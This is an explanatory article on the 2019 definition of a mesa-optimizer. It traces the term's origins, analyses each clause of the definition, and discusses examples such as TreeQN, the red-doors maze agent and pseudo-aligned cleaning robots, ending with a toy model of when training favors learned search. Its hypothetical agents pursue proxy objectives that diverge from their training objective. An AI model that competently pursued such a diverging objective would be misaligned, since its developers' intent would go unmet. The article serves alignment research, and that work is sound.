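# The 2019 Definition of a Mesa-Optimizer: Internal Search over an Explicitly Represented Objective

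## Training, search and optimization before 2019

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning model that runs an optimization process of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper on AI safety. They counted a model as an optimizer only if it internally searches among options for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Researchers have argued over that condition ever since. The paper examined where objectives come from. Developers choose the objective used to train a model. If the trained model then optimizes for an objective in its own computation, nobody chose that objective directly, and it may differ from the training objective.

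The definition relies on many ideas that are older than the paper, including search, a way of measuring optimization, and a long-running comparison between machine learning and biological evolution.

### How training selects a model

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Programmers set these numbers indirectly. They write an objective function, a rule that scores options so that they can be ranked, and run a procedure that adjusts the parameters to improve the score. For an image classifier, the score might reflect how often the network mislabels photographs. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts and receives rewards, the score is generally the expected return, which is the total reward the system collects on average.

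The usual training procedure is gradient descent. It starts from random parameters, calculates how a slight change in each one would alter the loss (a score for which lower is better), shifts them all a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L(θ) is the loss, the gradient ∇L(θ) collects its slopes with respect to each parameter, and the small number η sets the size of the step.

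In the vocabulary of Hubinger and colleagues, the training procedure is the base optimizer and the criterion by which it selects models is the base objective. The product is a learned algorithm, a neutral name for whatever computation the trained model performs. They write the result of ideal training as

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

where π_θ is the policy (the behavior) that the parameters θ produce, O_base is the base objective, E takes the average over training situations, and θ* is the setting with the highest average. Only the behavior enters the score. Two networks that act alike in every training situation get the same mark, whatever goes on inside them.

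### Search and heuristics

A program that plans a route through a small maze can show search in its simplest form. It generates options, compares them on a common scale and outputs the best one. Each route passes three junctions, each with a left and a right passage, so there are eight possible routes. The program lists them, traces each one on a map and scores it. A route that runs into a dead end scores zero, and a route that reaches the exit scores 100 minus the number of steps. If five routes fail and the other three reach the exit in 14, 20 and 26 steps, those three score 86, 80 and 74, and the program returns the 14-step route.

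An algorithm can search without listing every option. A network's parameters have far too many possible settings to list, so gradient descent moves from one setting to a slightly better one nearby. Hubinger and colleagues still count this as search, comparing learning algorithms, which search through parameters, to planning algorithms, which search through plans.

A walker can also get out of many mazes by keeping one hand on the left wall, without using a map or comparing where the passages lead. "Follow the left wall" is a heuristic, a rule that maps situations to actions without comparing alternatives. It works in any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary. It can fail when the target lies beside a free-standing block of walls, because the walker may circle forever without touching that block. Heuristics are enough for some tasks. For example, a few simple rules produce perfect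 play at tic-tac-toe, so a trained player doesn't need to look ahead.

The difference between the planner and the wall-follower is easiest to see when someone wants the program to do something new, such as avoid a flooded passage. The planner's owner only has to edit the scoring rule, but the wall-follower has no scoring rule to edit.

However, training may not distinguish a network that plans from one that follows heuristics. Suppose a base optimizer rewards networks for finding short routes out of mazes, and following the left wall happens to give the shortest route in every training maze. A network that plans and a network that follows the wall then earn identical scores. In a 2021 interview with Evan Hubinger on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, the host Daniel Filan suggested that behavior might be easier to reason about, since gradient descent mostly selects on behavior. Hubinger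 agreed that it does, but thought this made behavior a poor guide, because a model with an internal objective and a model with a bundle of heuristics can behave the same way throughout training and then act very differently in new situations.

Two models with different objectives can also behave identically in training. In Hubinger's example, developers train a model on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then put it in larger mazes where the arrow is somewhere in the middle. A model that learned to reach the exit and a model that learned to reach the arrow behave identically as long as the arrow is at the exit. He argued that which model training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

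### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to put a number on optimization in two essays of 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. The calculation needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure of the size of the space of outcomes, which can be a plain count if the space is finite. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved and divides by the total. The resulting fraction, p, is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Optimization power is then

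log₂(1/p) bits.

Each halving of the options is one bit. Hitting the best option in 1,024 takes ten bits, because 2 to the tenth power is 1,024, and hitting a target of about one in a million takes twenty. The maze planner exerts three bits when it picks the best of eight routes. If it had settled for the 20-step route, it would have exerted only two bits, because two of the eight routes are at least that good.

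Yudkowsky's example was a Toyota Corolla. Of all the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms, hardly any make a working car. The Corolla is not the best possible car, but its designers still had to find one of those rare arrangements.

The measure is only as good as the preference ordering it uses. Any sequence of thirty coin flips would count as thirty bits of optimization for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's answer was to ascribe preferences to a system only if doing so shortens the total description of what one observes, including the statement of the preferences. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because ascribing a preference for heads would not shorten the description "it always lands heads."

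One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a statistical objection that this does not fully answer. If any optimizer that might be present would exert at least 100 bits, a ten-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that a measure that ignores time and computing resources will usually rank exhaustive search as the best algorithm. Yudkowsky accounted for resources separately, suggesting in the essay that intelligence be measured by dividing optimization power by the resources used.

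Hubinger and colleagues adopted the unit and described it as the number of times an optimizer can divide its search space in half. They applied it to policies, whereas Yudkowsky had mostly applied it to outcomes. The unit is incomplete for their purposes because it measures only the result, not the mechanism that produced it. A wall-follower that happens upon the 14-step route has also hit a one-in-eight target. Yudkowsky came close to this issue when he discussed Deep Blue, the chess computer. He wrote that its programmers did their optimization once, while the machine had to optimize each game individually. In a trained model, optimization can likewise happen during training or while the model runs, and the number of bits in the final result does not show which.

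### Optimization daemons and the evolution analogy

Evolution was the standard example of one optimization process producing another. On the last day of 2003, Wei Dai asked SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, why humans are not faithful servants of their genes. He suggested that genes influenced brains in their own favor through hardwired desires and through the philosophies of life that children learn from those around them. Birth control had made the desires easy to bypass, and he thought rival ideas were now spreading too fast for the philosophies to keep up. He expected that a superintelligence would find it trivial to get around any desires or constraints its makers wired in. Dai reprints the message in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, where he recalls that it went mostly unnoticed and guesses that MIRI reinvented the idea around 2016.

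The reinvented version was called an "optimization daemon". Yudkowsky described it in *Optimization daemons*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. The LessWrong Wiki's entry of the same name dates the article to "probably in 2016". According to the article, a system under heavy optimization pressure can become an optimizer itself, and is then a daemon of the process that produced it. For example, natural selection favored DNA that made organisms good at reproducing, and in one case the DNA came to specify a brain that could plan. Selection kept such brains because their goals at first went along with reproduction. Then brains began to create and share ideas, their capabilities rose fast, and in the new circumstances their goals no longer reliably matched the replication of DNA.

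Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* discusses why natural selection did not simply build brains that wanted to reproduce as much as possible. Selection responds only to a trait's actual consequences, whereas understanding how an adaptation contributes to reproductive success takes abstract reasoning that people have managed for less than two centuries. A taste for sugar or a love of one's children could raise the fitness of an ancestor who had no concept of fitness.

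Arbital also gave four conditions for safety, at least one of which should hold wherever there is optimization pressure. The pressure might be known to be too weak to create daemons. The space of candidates might be too restricted to contain any; the entry's example was a non-recurrent three-layer network with fewer than a trillion neurons, which would "probably" be safe. Otherwise, the AI would have to understand the problem well enough to avoid making daemons, or make only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties. The last two conditions assume an AI that already understands what it is building, so gradient descent cannot meet them.

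By then some researchers were discussing the idea. The LessWrong Wiki lists two posts on daemons that Jessica Taylor wrote at MIRI in February 2017. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, tentatively accepted that daemons would be catastrophic if developers could not train robust models.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) kept the evolution analogy. It described evolution as, to a first approximation, a base optimizer whose base objective is inclusive genetic fitness, the success of an organism's genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected. According to the paper, humans also run goal-directed optimization in their brains, so they can do things that have no precedent in their evolutionary history, such as building computers. They can also do badly on the base objective, for instance when they decide not to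 have children.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues called the comparison with evolution an evocative analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof", but did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They also noted that gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly, while evolution selects DNA, which shapes a brain only indirectly. The comparison makes it plausible that selection for one thing can produce a system that pursues another, but it gives no estimate of how often gradient descent would do so.

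### From "daemon" to "mesa"

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) described the daemon framework as potentially misleading and was meant to replace it. According to the paper, the word "daemon" came out of discussions of humans and evolution and carried anthropomorphic connotations. Arbital, for example, imagined an AI "suddenly taken over by an erupting daemon" whose goal had once correlated with the amount of available memory, which suggests a host and a separate intruder. In the 2019 account of deep learning, there is one neural network, and "mesa-optimizer" describes the kind of algorithm it implements. The paper warned against taking the term to mean a subagent that emerges inside the network. It also did not generally assume an intelligent designer that decides to create a mesa-optimizer, since the base optimizer is usually just a training algorithm.

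"Mesa" is a counterpart to "meta". A meta-optimizer works one level above the base optimizer and tries to produce a good one, as when engineers train one system to tune the gradient descent of another. A mesa-optimizer is one level below the base optimizer, among the models it selects. In meta-optimization the task itself is optimization, whereas mesa-optimization can arise on any task if a model that optimizes happens to do the task well.

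The prefix in "mesa-optimizer" comes from Joe Cheal, a writer on neuro-linguistic programming (a school of self-improvement and therapy), who was looking for an opposite to "meta" and proposed "mesa", a Greek word for "inside" or "within". *Risks from Learned Optimization* glosses it as "below". A reader who posts as sam 4 objected that "meta" is closer to "after" and "mesa" to "within", but the name stayed in use. The word also appears in *Embedded Agency* (2018), an essay on related problems by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who is also an author of the 2019 paper. Demski and Garrabrant substantially updated every version of the essay in August 2020, so the current text is weak evidence that anyone used the word in 2018.

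Once training has ended, the base objective plays no further part in what a model computes. The wall-following network learned its rule through training on its trainers' objective, but it contains no objective itself. The planning network contains a scoring rule, which may or may not agree with the trainers' objective. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that it would be hard to tell which description fits an ordinary trained network, partly because researchers could read so little of its internals and partly because nobody had a general and precise definition of "optimizer". Their definition of a mesa-optimizer therefore had to specify when a trained system has an objective of its own, which neither the training score nor a count of bits could determine.

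## The definition clause by clause, and the reasons for it

According to Hubinger and colleagues, a system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for options that score high on an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". The space can contain outputs, policies, plans, strategies or anything similar. A mesa-optimizer is a learned algorithm that meets this definition. The paper's glossary gives a slightly looser version, which requires the objective function to be "internally-represented" but doesn't say "explicitly".

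### Internally

"Internally" means that the system itself must run the search. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but Hubinger and colleagues place the search behind it in the human designer, who looked through possible tools for holding water. The cap runs no optimization algorithm, so it is only a product of optimization, and the designer is the optimizer.

The bottle cap example comes from Filan's 2018 essay *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. Filan objected to definitions, among which he counted Yudkowsky's, that say a system optimizes an objective whenever the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap easily meets such a definition, because without it the water would probably evaporate or spill.

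Filan admitted that this was not a very strong counterexample. Yudkowsky ascribes preferences to a system only if they shorten its description, and "a rigid object of a certain shape" is already a short description of a lid. Filan therefore added a second case, his own liver, which is hard to describe simply. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would be dead and his bank balance would be much lower, and it is hard to think of anything the liver could do to make the balance much higher. By the test, then, the liver is optimizing his bank balance. This seemed wrong to him, since the liver detoxifies blood and helps digestion. He attributed the connection to evolution, which produced the liver while selecting for organisms that reproduce. A body that can reproduce can also earn money.

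In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argued that the test, which compares a system with its absence, also misses some optimizers. Filan adapted the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's cases in which a person seems responsible for an act even though she could not have done otherwise. For instance, if a second planner would take over if the first were missing, removing the first would not change the result, even though the first is still planning.

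Filan concluded that a definition should refer to the algorithm's internal details. He wanted this because a programmer might train a neural network to control something without realizing that the network chose its actions by optimizing a metric of its own. If people could recognize optimization from the source code, they could find this out before running the network.

The bottle cap and the liver rule out one behavioral test, but not all of them. One commenter on the essay imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on its bottle in far more circumstances than an ordinary cap, including ones somebody had arranged in order to remove it. On this view, an optimizer is a system that reaches its result across many different environments. An ordinary cap's behavior is enough to show that it fails this condition.

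Most image classifiers, like the bottle cap, are not optimizers under the definition. Gradient descent searches for parameters that give few errors, and the trained network applies those parameters to each photograph. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that such networks are "not, in general" performing optimization. The qualification matters because the definition does not rule out a classifier that runs a search, if training happened to produce one.

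### Searching through a search space

A search has to consider alternatives. A lookup table does not, because it stores a separate output for every input and retrieves the one it needs. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model of this kind will never be a mesa-optimizer.

A lookup table can nevertheless give exactly the same answers as an optimizer. Suppose someone runs the maze planner on every maze in a collection and records each route it returns. The planner is an optimizer because it compares routes and picks the one with the best score. The table of recorded routes returns the same routes for those mazes without comparing any, so it is not an optimizer. If the collection contained every possible maze, no experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two apart.

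For Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, meaning the algorithm it physically implements, and not on its input-output behavior. A complete lookup table could produce the same outputs as a search algorithm without searching, but such a table is mostly a theoretical possibility. A five-by-five maze has 40 places where an inner wall could stand, so a table for mazes of that size would have to cover 2⁴⁰ layouts, or about 1.1 trillion. Real systems with different algorithms will usually behave differently on some inputs, even if they agree on everything their developers tested.

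Another commenter on Filan's essay denied that there is any such property to find. The commenter argued that people see agents and optimizers where they do not understand how something works. Bubbles in boiling water, in the commenter's example, are born, grow, split and die much as bacteria do, but they do not seem alive to anyone who knows the physics. Filan replied that he could fully understand and reproduce a program that runs UCB, a standard algorithm for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs, and it would still seem to be an optimization algorithm. The exchange does not settle the matter, but it shows that the 2019 definition assumes that whether a system is searching does not depend on what an observer knows.

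The clause does not restrict the kind of option, so a chess program that compares single moves qualifies, as does a planner that compares whole sequences of actions. The definition also sets no minimum number of options and requires no particular method of comparing them. Read literally, it might even count a classifier that scores a thousand labels and outputs the top one as searching a very small space, so the paper's examples are a clearer guide to what counts as search than the definition itself.

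### Scoring high on an explicit objective

An optimizer has to look for options that score high, but it does not have to find the best one. A maze planner that stops searching early and returns a 20-step route when a 14-step route exists is still an optimizer. Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the paper, made a similar point in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), an essay based on a talk about the paper. He wrote that a system competently pursuing its goal would be worrying even if its actions were not strictly optimal.

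A search for low scores, such as gradient descent on a loss, also qualifies, because minimizing a quantity is the same as maximizing its negative. In the AXRP interview, Filan used this equivalence to test what it means for an objective to be explicit. He described a maze program by an incompetent programmer, in which the variable "my_utility" holds a function that favors the longest path and the function "my_maximizer" picks the option with the lowest value. The two mistakes cancel out, so the program finds the shortest path, although someone who went by the names without reading the code behind them would get the objective backwards. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of the function labeled "utility".

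An explicit objective is therefore whatever function the search uses to rank its options, whether or not it is labeled as an objective. Filan then asked about ordinary but imperfect optimizers. If a program has one function written into it but its flawed search reliably increases another, it is unclear which is the objective. Hubinger replied that he used "mesa-optimizer" only for models with a relatively coherent objective and search process, and that lots of models have neither. His reply adds a coherence condition that is not in the written definition.

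The objective must also be inside the system, so the reward used in training does not count. In standard reinforcement learning, the training process uses the reward to adjust the policy between actions, but the policy has no access to the reward function when it makes a decision. Mikulik argued that a system cannot pursue something it cannot directly access. At best, the policy contains an accurate representation of the reward.

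This clause excludes systems that merely act as if they had a goal. Hubinger's example was OpenAI Five, a set of agents trained to play the video game *Dota 2* at a relatively professional level. Anyone who watched them would say that they were trying to win. He guessed that they contained many heuristics, not very much search and no very coherent objective. The heuristics helped the agents win because gradient descent had selected them for that. Nobody had checked this inside the network, so OpenAI Five illustrates the clause but is not a confirmed case of such a system.

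### TreeQN, a network with search built in

Hubinger and colleagues gave TreeQN as a concrete example of a neural network that optimizes. *TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) introduced the network for playing games. It encodes the current state of the game as a list of numbers. For each available action, one learned function predicts the next state and another predicts the immediate reward. The network repeats these predictions from every new state, producing a tree of all possible action sequences up to a fixed depth. A third learned function estimates the value of the states at the ends of the branches.

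The network then works backwards through the tree to score the actions available now. In the simplest version, the score of action a in state z is

Q(z, a) = r(z, a) + γ max_a′ Q(z′, a′)

where r is the predicted reward, z′ is the predicted next state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, and γ is a number below one that discounts later rewards. At the last level of the tree, the estimated value of the final state replaces the maximum.

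Suppose γ is 0.9 and the tree is two actions deep. Moving left brings no immediate reward, and its best continuation also brings no reward but leads to a state worth 10. Its score is 0 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 10), or 8.1. Moving right brings a reward of 3, and its best continuation brings 1 more and leads to a state worth 2, so its score is 3 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 2), or 5.52. The network rates left higher, although moving right brings a larger immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues trained a version that replaces the maximum with a weighted average, which gives better actions more weight, so that training could adjust every branch and not only the best one.

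TreeQN appears to satisfy each clause. It runs the search itself at every step of the game, its options are sequences of actions, and the functions that score them are identifiable parts of the network. Hubinger and colleagues called it an optimizer by design. They suggested that a flexible enough network with no built-in tree could in principle learn a similar algorithm without any programmer deciding to include a search.

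However, Farquhar and colleagues said that one could also view TreeQN as a method without planning, in which a network with an unusual shape estimates the value of each action, because training tied the predicted states only weakly to the real game. The trained agents they inspected frequently did not go on to take the actions on the highest-scoring branches. An agent that rebuilds its tree at every step will sometimes change course anyway, but Farquhar and colleagues also noted that training could lead the network to use the tree's computation in any way that improved the estimates. TreeQN beat a comparable network without a tree in eight of nine Atari games. Even a tree one action deep helped considerably, and in most of those games a second level made no clear difference. Recognizing a search that nobody designed will be even harder than working out what a network does with a tree that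 its designers put there.

TreeQN also helps to explain why the paper warned against picturing a mesa-optimizer as a subagent. The network as a whole searches, although the parts that encode the screen or predict a reward do not search on their own. Under the paper's definition, the whole network would be a mesa-optimizer if training had produced the search. Mikulik wrote that he and his co-authors had earlier used "inner optimizer" but dropped it because it did not accurately reflect the concept.

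Filan asked Hubinger whether searching for a plan for the year, deciding to play Go, and then searching for good moves would make him a mesa-mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thought it probably wouldn't, because the same machinery would be doing both searches with different objectives. A further level would require a system that searches over possible optimization algorithms and selects one, as gradient descent does when it produces a mesa-optimizer.

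### Mesa-objective and behavioral objective

The mesa-objective is the criterion that a mesa-optimizer actually uses to choose among its options. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished it from the behavioral objective, which is what a system appears to be optimizing. They defined the behavioral objective more precisely as the objective recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a reward function from observed behavior.

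Training, in the formula given earlier, looks for parameters θ whose policy π_θ scores well on the base objective. If the network is a mesa-optimizer that is perfect at its own task, that policy is itself the result of a maximization:

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The network finds its policy by maximizing the mesa-objective O_mesa, which depends on its parameters. The base optimizer scores only the policy, not O_mesa.

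The mesa-objective and the behavioral objective should be much the same for a mesa-optimizer that works well. Hubinger said on AXRP that he hoped this would be true in most cases where a model has a meaningful mesa-objective. The two can differ if the optimizer makes mistakes. The paper describes a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence, and which wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is completely destroyed. An observer would conclude that the robot's objective is a clean room, but the robot would stop cleaning if that belief were corrected.

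A system can have a behavioral objective without having a mesa-objective. OpenAI Five might be such a system. When Filan suggested a thermostat, Hubinger agreed that it was probably a good example, although he thought it was almost too simple to have even a behavioral objective. The paper says that arguably every system has a behavioral objective, including bricks and bottle caps.

The reason is that an observer can always construct an objective that fits. Let π(s) be whatever a system does in situation s, and define

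O(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

Any system scores 1 in every situation, the highest possible score, on the objective of behaving exactly as it does. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly maximizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A test that requires only that some objective fit the behavior would therefore count everything as an optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues took the construction from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). Leike and colleagues had used it for a different purpose, to show that a suitable reward function exists for any acceptable behavior that is possible. They took the set H of all histories (sequences of actions and observations) in which an agent behaves as its user intends, and defined a reward that the agent receives every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. An agent that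 maximizes this reward will always stay within H. If H instead contains whatever a given system does, that system maximizes the reward perfectly.

Such an objective is useless for prediction, since nobody can write it down without already knowing what the system does. This argument works against a behavioral definition that accepts any objective, but it is much weaker against one that accepts only simple objectives, or only those that help to predict behavior in new situations. Yudkowsky had already proposed a restriction of this kind in 2008. Hubinger and colleagues themselves accepted that behavioral objectives can be meaningful, and wrote that an optimizer is more likely than other systems to have a meaningful one.

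### The red doors

The paper's main example of a harmful difference between objectives is an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes is red. In those mazes, an objective that gives 1 for reaching something red is equivalent. Developers then put the agent in new mazes, where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors.

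| What the agent reaches | Base objective: reach a door | Alternative: reach something red |
|---|---|---|
| Red door (training) | 1 | 1 |
| Blue door (new mazes) | 1 | 0 |
| Red object that is not a door (new mazes) | 0 | 1 |

*Utility ≠ Reward* describes three possible results. The agent might find the blue doors as well as it found the red ones. It might be so unfamiliar with its surroundings that it twitches or walks into walls. Or it might skillfully navigate to the red objects in maze after maze. Mikulik was concerned about the last result, because the agent can still navigate but uses that ability for something its developers did not intend.

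Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective in new situations as well as old ones. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but not across the situations it might meet later. A mesa-optimizer that seeks red things is pseudo-aligned. These terms apply only to systems with a mesa-objective. An agent that walks toward red because of a simple heuristic could behave the same way but would be neither robustly aligned nor pseudo-aligned, so walking to the red object does not show that an agent is a mesa-optimizer.

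More training on the same mazes would not necessarily help, as another example in the paper shows. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective depends only on the lamp. A mesa-optimizer that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The base optimizer selects models by their output, so it has no basis for choosing between these two. This is true even though the timing of the reward, which arrives with the light and not with the press, is a clue to the base objective.

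The paper lists several ways in which pseudo-alignment can arise, mostly using cleaning robots as examples. A mesa-optimizer may pursue a proxy that correlates with the base objective in training. A robot whose objective is the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor will keep the floor clean until it finds a way to scatter the dust and sweep again. A robot whose objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner will also clean well until it finds that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. Sometimes the network cannot represent the base objective exactly and learns an approximation. Sometimes a mistake hides the difference between the two objectives, as it did for the robot that believed it was destroying dirt.

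The paper defines the inner alignment problem as eliminating the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and the outer alignment problem as eliminating the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. If the programmers wanted the maze agent to reach doors, the reward was correct and the trip to the red object is an inner alignment failure. If they wanted it to leave the building, and some doors lead only to cupboards, the reward was wrong, which is an outer alignment problem. Later writers often use "inner alignment" more broadly, but in the 2019 sense it requires a mesa-optimizer.

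Hubinger and colleagues presented the inner problem as one kind of "reward-result gap", Leike and colleagues' term for the difference between the reward model that trains an agent and the reward function the agent seems to be optimizing. The term covers more than the inner problem, since Leike and colleagues gave many causes for the gap that don't involve a second objective, such as rewards that come too rarely, training that stalls, or an agent that explores too little. The 2019 paper added the possibility that an agent gets the wrong result because it is competently pursuing an objective of its own.

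The paper also considers a route to safety that doesn't require solving both problems. Developers might be able to prevent mesa-optimizers from arising, and then there would be no inner gap to close. Mikulik also suggested that training might produce an acceptable mesa-objective directly, without first matching it to the base objective, but admitted it was unclear how this would work in practice.

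### Why the authors chose search

The paper's argument depends on a system having an objective that stays the same when its situation changes. Otherwise there is nothing definite to compare with the base objective, and no reason to expect the system to pursue the wrong goal competently. The criterion used in a search is a candidate for such an objective. Hubinger explained in the interview that if a model searches a large space of options and selects some by a criterion, it puts a lot of optimization power into satisfying that criterion. The criterion has then become "an objective of sorts", and people have good reason to care whether they like it.

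An objective found in this way is also less ambiguous than one inferred from behavior. Research on inverse reinforcement learning had already shown that several reward functions can usually explain the same behavior, as with the button and the lamp. If researchers could see the search itself, they could check which of the two the network uses to rank its plans.

Search also gives a reason to expect a system to pursue the same objective under distributional shift, when it meets situations unlike those in training. A mesa-optimizer calculates its behavior from its mesa-objective each time, so Hubinger and colleagues expected it to keep optimizing that objective more reliably than the base objective. Mikulik developed this argument in an online discussion of how selectors, which choose among options, differ from controllers, which steer by feedback without comparing options. He argued that a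 selector given a very different input will still select an output that scores well on its objective, because that is how selectors work. A controller seems more likely to stop working altogether.

The two maze programs show what he meant. In a maze with a free-standing block of walls, the planner still compares routes and returns the highest-scoring one, provided its map is accurate. The wall-follower may fail there, but it does not pursue a different goal when it does.

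Mikulik gave a second, more practical reason for restricting the term "optimizer" to selectors. An agent trained by reinforcement learning is always in the position of a controller, since it receives observations and outputs actions one after another. If every controller counted as an optimizer, every such agent would too, and the term would not distinguish agents that optimize from agents that do not.

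Hubinger wanted a mechanistic definition, one that refers to how a system works inside, mainly because it lets researchers estimate how often mesa-optimizers will arise. To find out whether the inductive biases of training favor optimizers, they have to know what an optimizer looks like inside and, for example, how simple it is. He compared this with a definition based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which ascribes goals to a system when doing so predicts its behavior. Hubinger did not think such a definition was necessarily wrong. But "well described as an optimizer" covers many different mechanisms, and it is very hard to say how simple they are as a group or how likely gradient descent is to find one of them.

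Mikulik also preferred to study a model's internals. In *Utility ≠ Reward* he wrote that understanding how a model makes decisions feels more explanatory than generalizing about its behavior. He thought researchers had given the internal approach little attention, so some of its results might be easy to obtain. He still thought both approaches could be useful and said it was unclear whether either was better.

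### The authors' doubts

In the paper's eighth footnote, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that their ultimate worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They thought this assumption was reasonable, but added that "it is unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient".

If search is not necessary, a system could consistently pursue a harmful objective and still fall outside the definition. If search is not sufficient, some systems will meet the definition without having an objective worth worrying about. The footnote offers no evidence on either point and says the assumption will probably need further work.

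Mikulik had fairly low confidence in his argument about unfamiliar inputs. It seemed plausible to him that a system could behave coherently across a very broad range of situations without selecting among options. Since behavior does the damage, he thought a purely behavioral distinction would be good, but he and his co-authors had not managed to find one. In his essay, he uses "optimizer" more as a metaphor for a goal-directed system than as a claim about its structure, which is much looser than the paper's definition. Hubinger kept closer to the written definition, but he conceded in the interview that it may not cover every kind of model that ought to concern people.

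A mechanistic definition also needs to be precise enough to apply. The paper says that optimization had no formal specification, which made it difficult to use methods that automatically verify a network's properties. In a later review of his own essay, Filan still believed that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. But as far as he knew, nobody had produced the definition he had asked for, one that would let people identify an optimizer without running it. Mikulik said that the vagueness of the concepts was his biggest worry about whether concerns over mesa-optimizers were legitimate.

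## Whether training favors search

Hubinger and colleagues used theoretical considerations instead of examples to discuss whether training would produce mesa-optimizers, because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Their main reason for expecting it was that search copes well with variety. On the AXRP podcast, Hubinger likewise pointed to how search generalizes.

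Hubinger and colleagues hypothesized that reaching a given level of performance in an environment takes some minimum amount of optimization power, measured in bits. Training can supply those bits by selecting a finely tuned network, or the network can supply them by selecting its actions as it runs. Most networks of the time took far more computation to train than to run, so they expected training to supply most of the bits and produce a network of heuristics. They thought this approach was already insufficient for Go, chess and shogi, where the best programs ran a hand-written tree search guided by learned heuristics.

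Search has an advantage when most situations are new, because it only has to find a good action for the current situation, whereas a heuristic has to work in every situation the network might encounter.

### A toy model

Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It can spend some of them on a search that supplies x bits in whatever situation the network meets. Let f(x) be the cost of learning that search. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into heuristics, and because each situation needs its own, each gets only a share of (P − f(x))/N. The search is not divided in this way, since the network runs it afresh every time. The total for each situation is

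T(x) = (P − f(x))/N + x, where f(x) ≤ P.

Hubinger and colleagues assumed that training finds the x that maximizes this total. One more bit of search adds a bit in every situation but removes f′(x)/N bits of heuristics, where f′(x) is the amount of the training budget the extra bit uses. If each extra bit uses more than the last, search is worth adding until f′(x) = N or the budget runs out. A larger N therefore justifies more search.

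The paper contains no numbers, but as an illustration, let P = 1000 and f(x) = x². Then f′(x) = 2x, and the best x is N/2, up to a limit of about 31.6, where the search alone uses all 1,000 bits.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Heuristic bits per situation | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

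Search hardly matters with ten kinds of situation, but with a hundred it triples the total, and the whole training budget goes to it. Performance still falls as N rises, but much less with search than without.

The result depends on the shape of f. In this illustration the first fraction of a bit takes up almost no capacity, so training always favors a little search. Suppose instead that any search at all requires 400 bits of set-up, so that f(x) = 400 + x². With N = 10 kinds of situation, the best network that searches then totals 62.5 bits, compared with 100 from heuristics alone. The two are equal at N = 40, and at N = 100 search is ahead by 24.5 to 10. Hubinger and colleagues did not estimate f for any real network, so the model implies that more kinds of situation favor search, but not how many are needed.

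### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that f does not depend on N. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues justified it by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, their online version of the argument, called this "blatantly false" for any realistic optimizer. Efficient searches exploit the structure of their problems. For example, it is hard in general to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, but it is easy if every clause has at most two terms. A learned search would also have to incorporate what the model had already learned in training, or it would repeat that work.

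One author replied that the cost would vary, but that environments differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard it is to optimize in them. The model's result depends heavily on this point. If the cost in the illustration were Nx²/10, which matches the earlier cost at N = 10, the best x would be 5 for every N up to 400 and search would always add 2.5 bits, so more variety would no longer favor more search.

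The model also assumes that every situation needs its own policy. Another reader pointed out that GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks with a single policy of predicting text. Heuristics that carry over from one task to another make the effective N smaller. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that N was somewhat vague, because one can divide an environment into situations at several levels.

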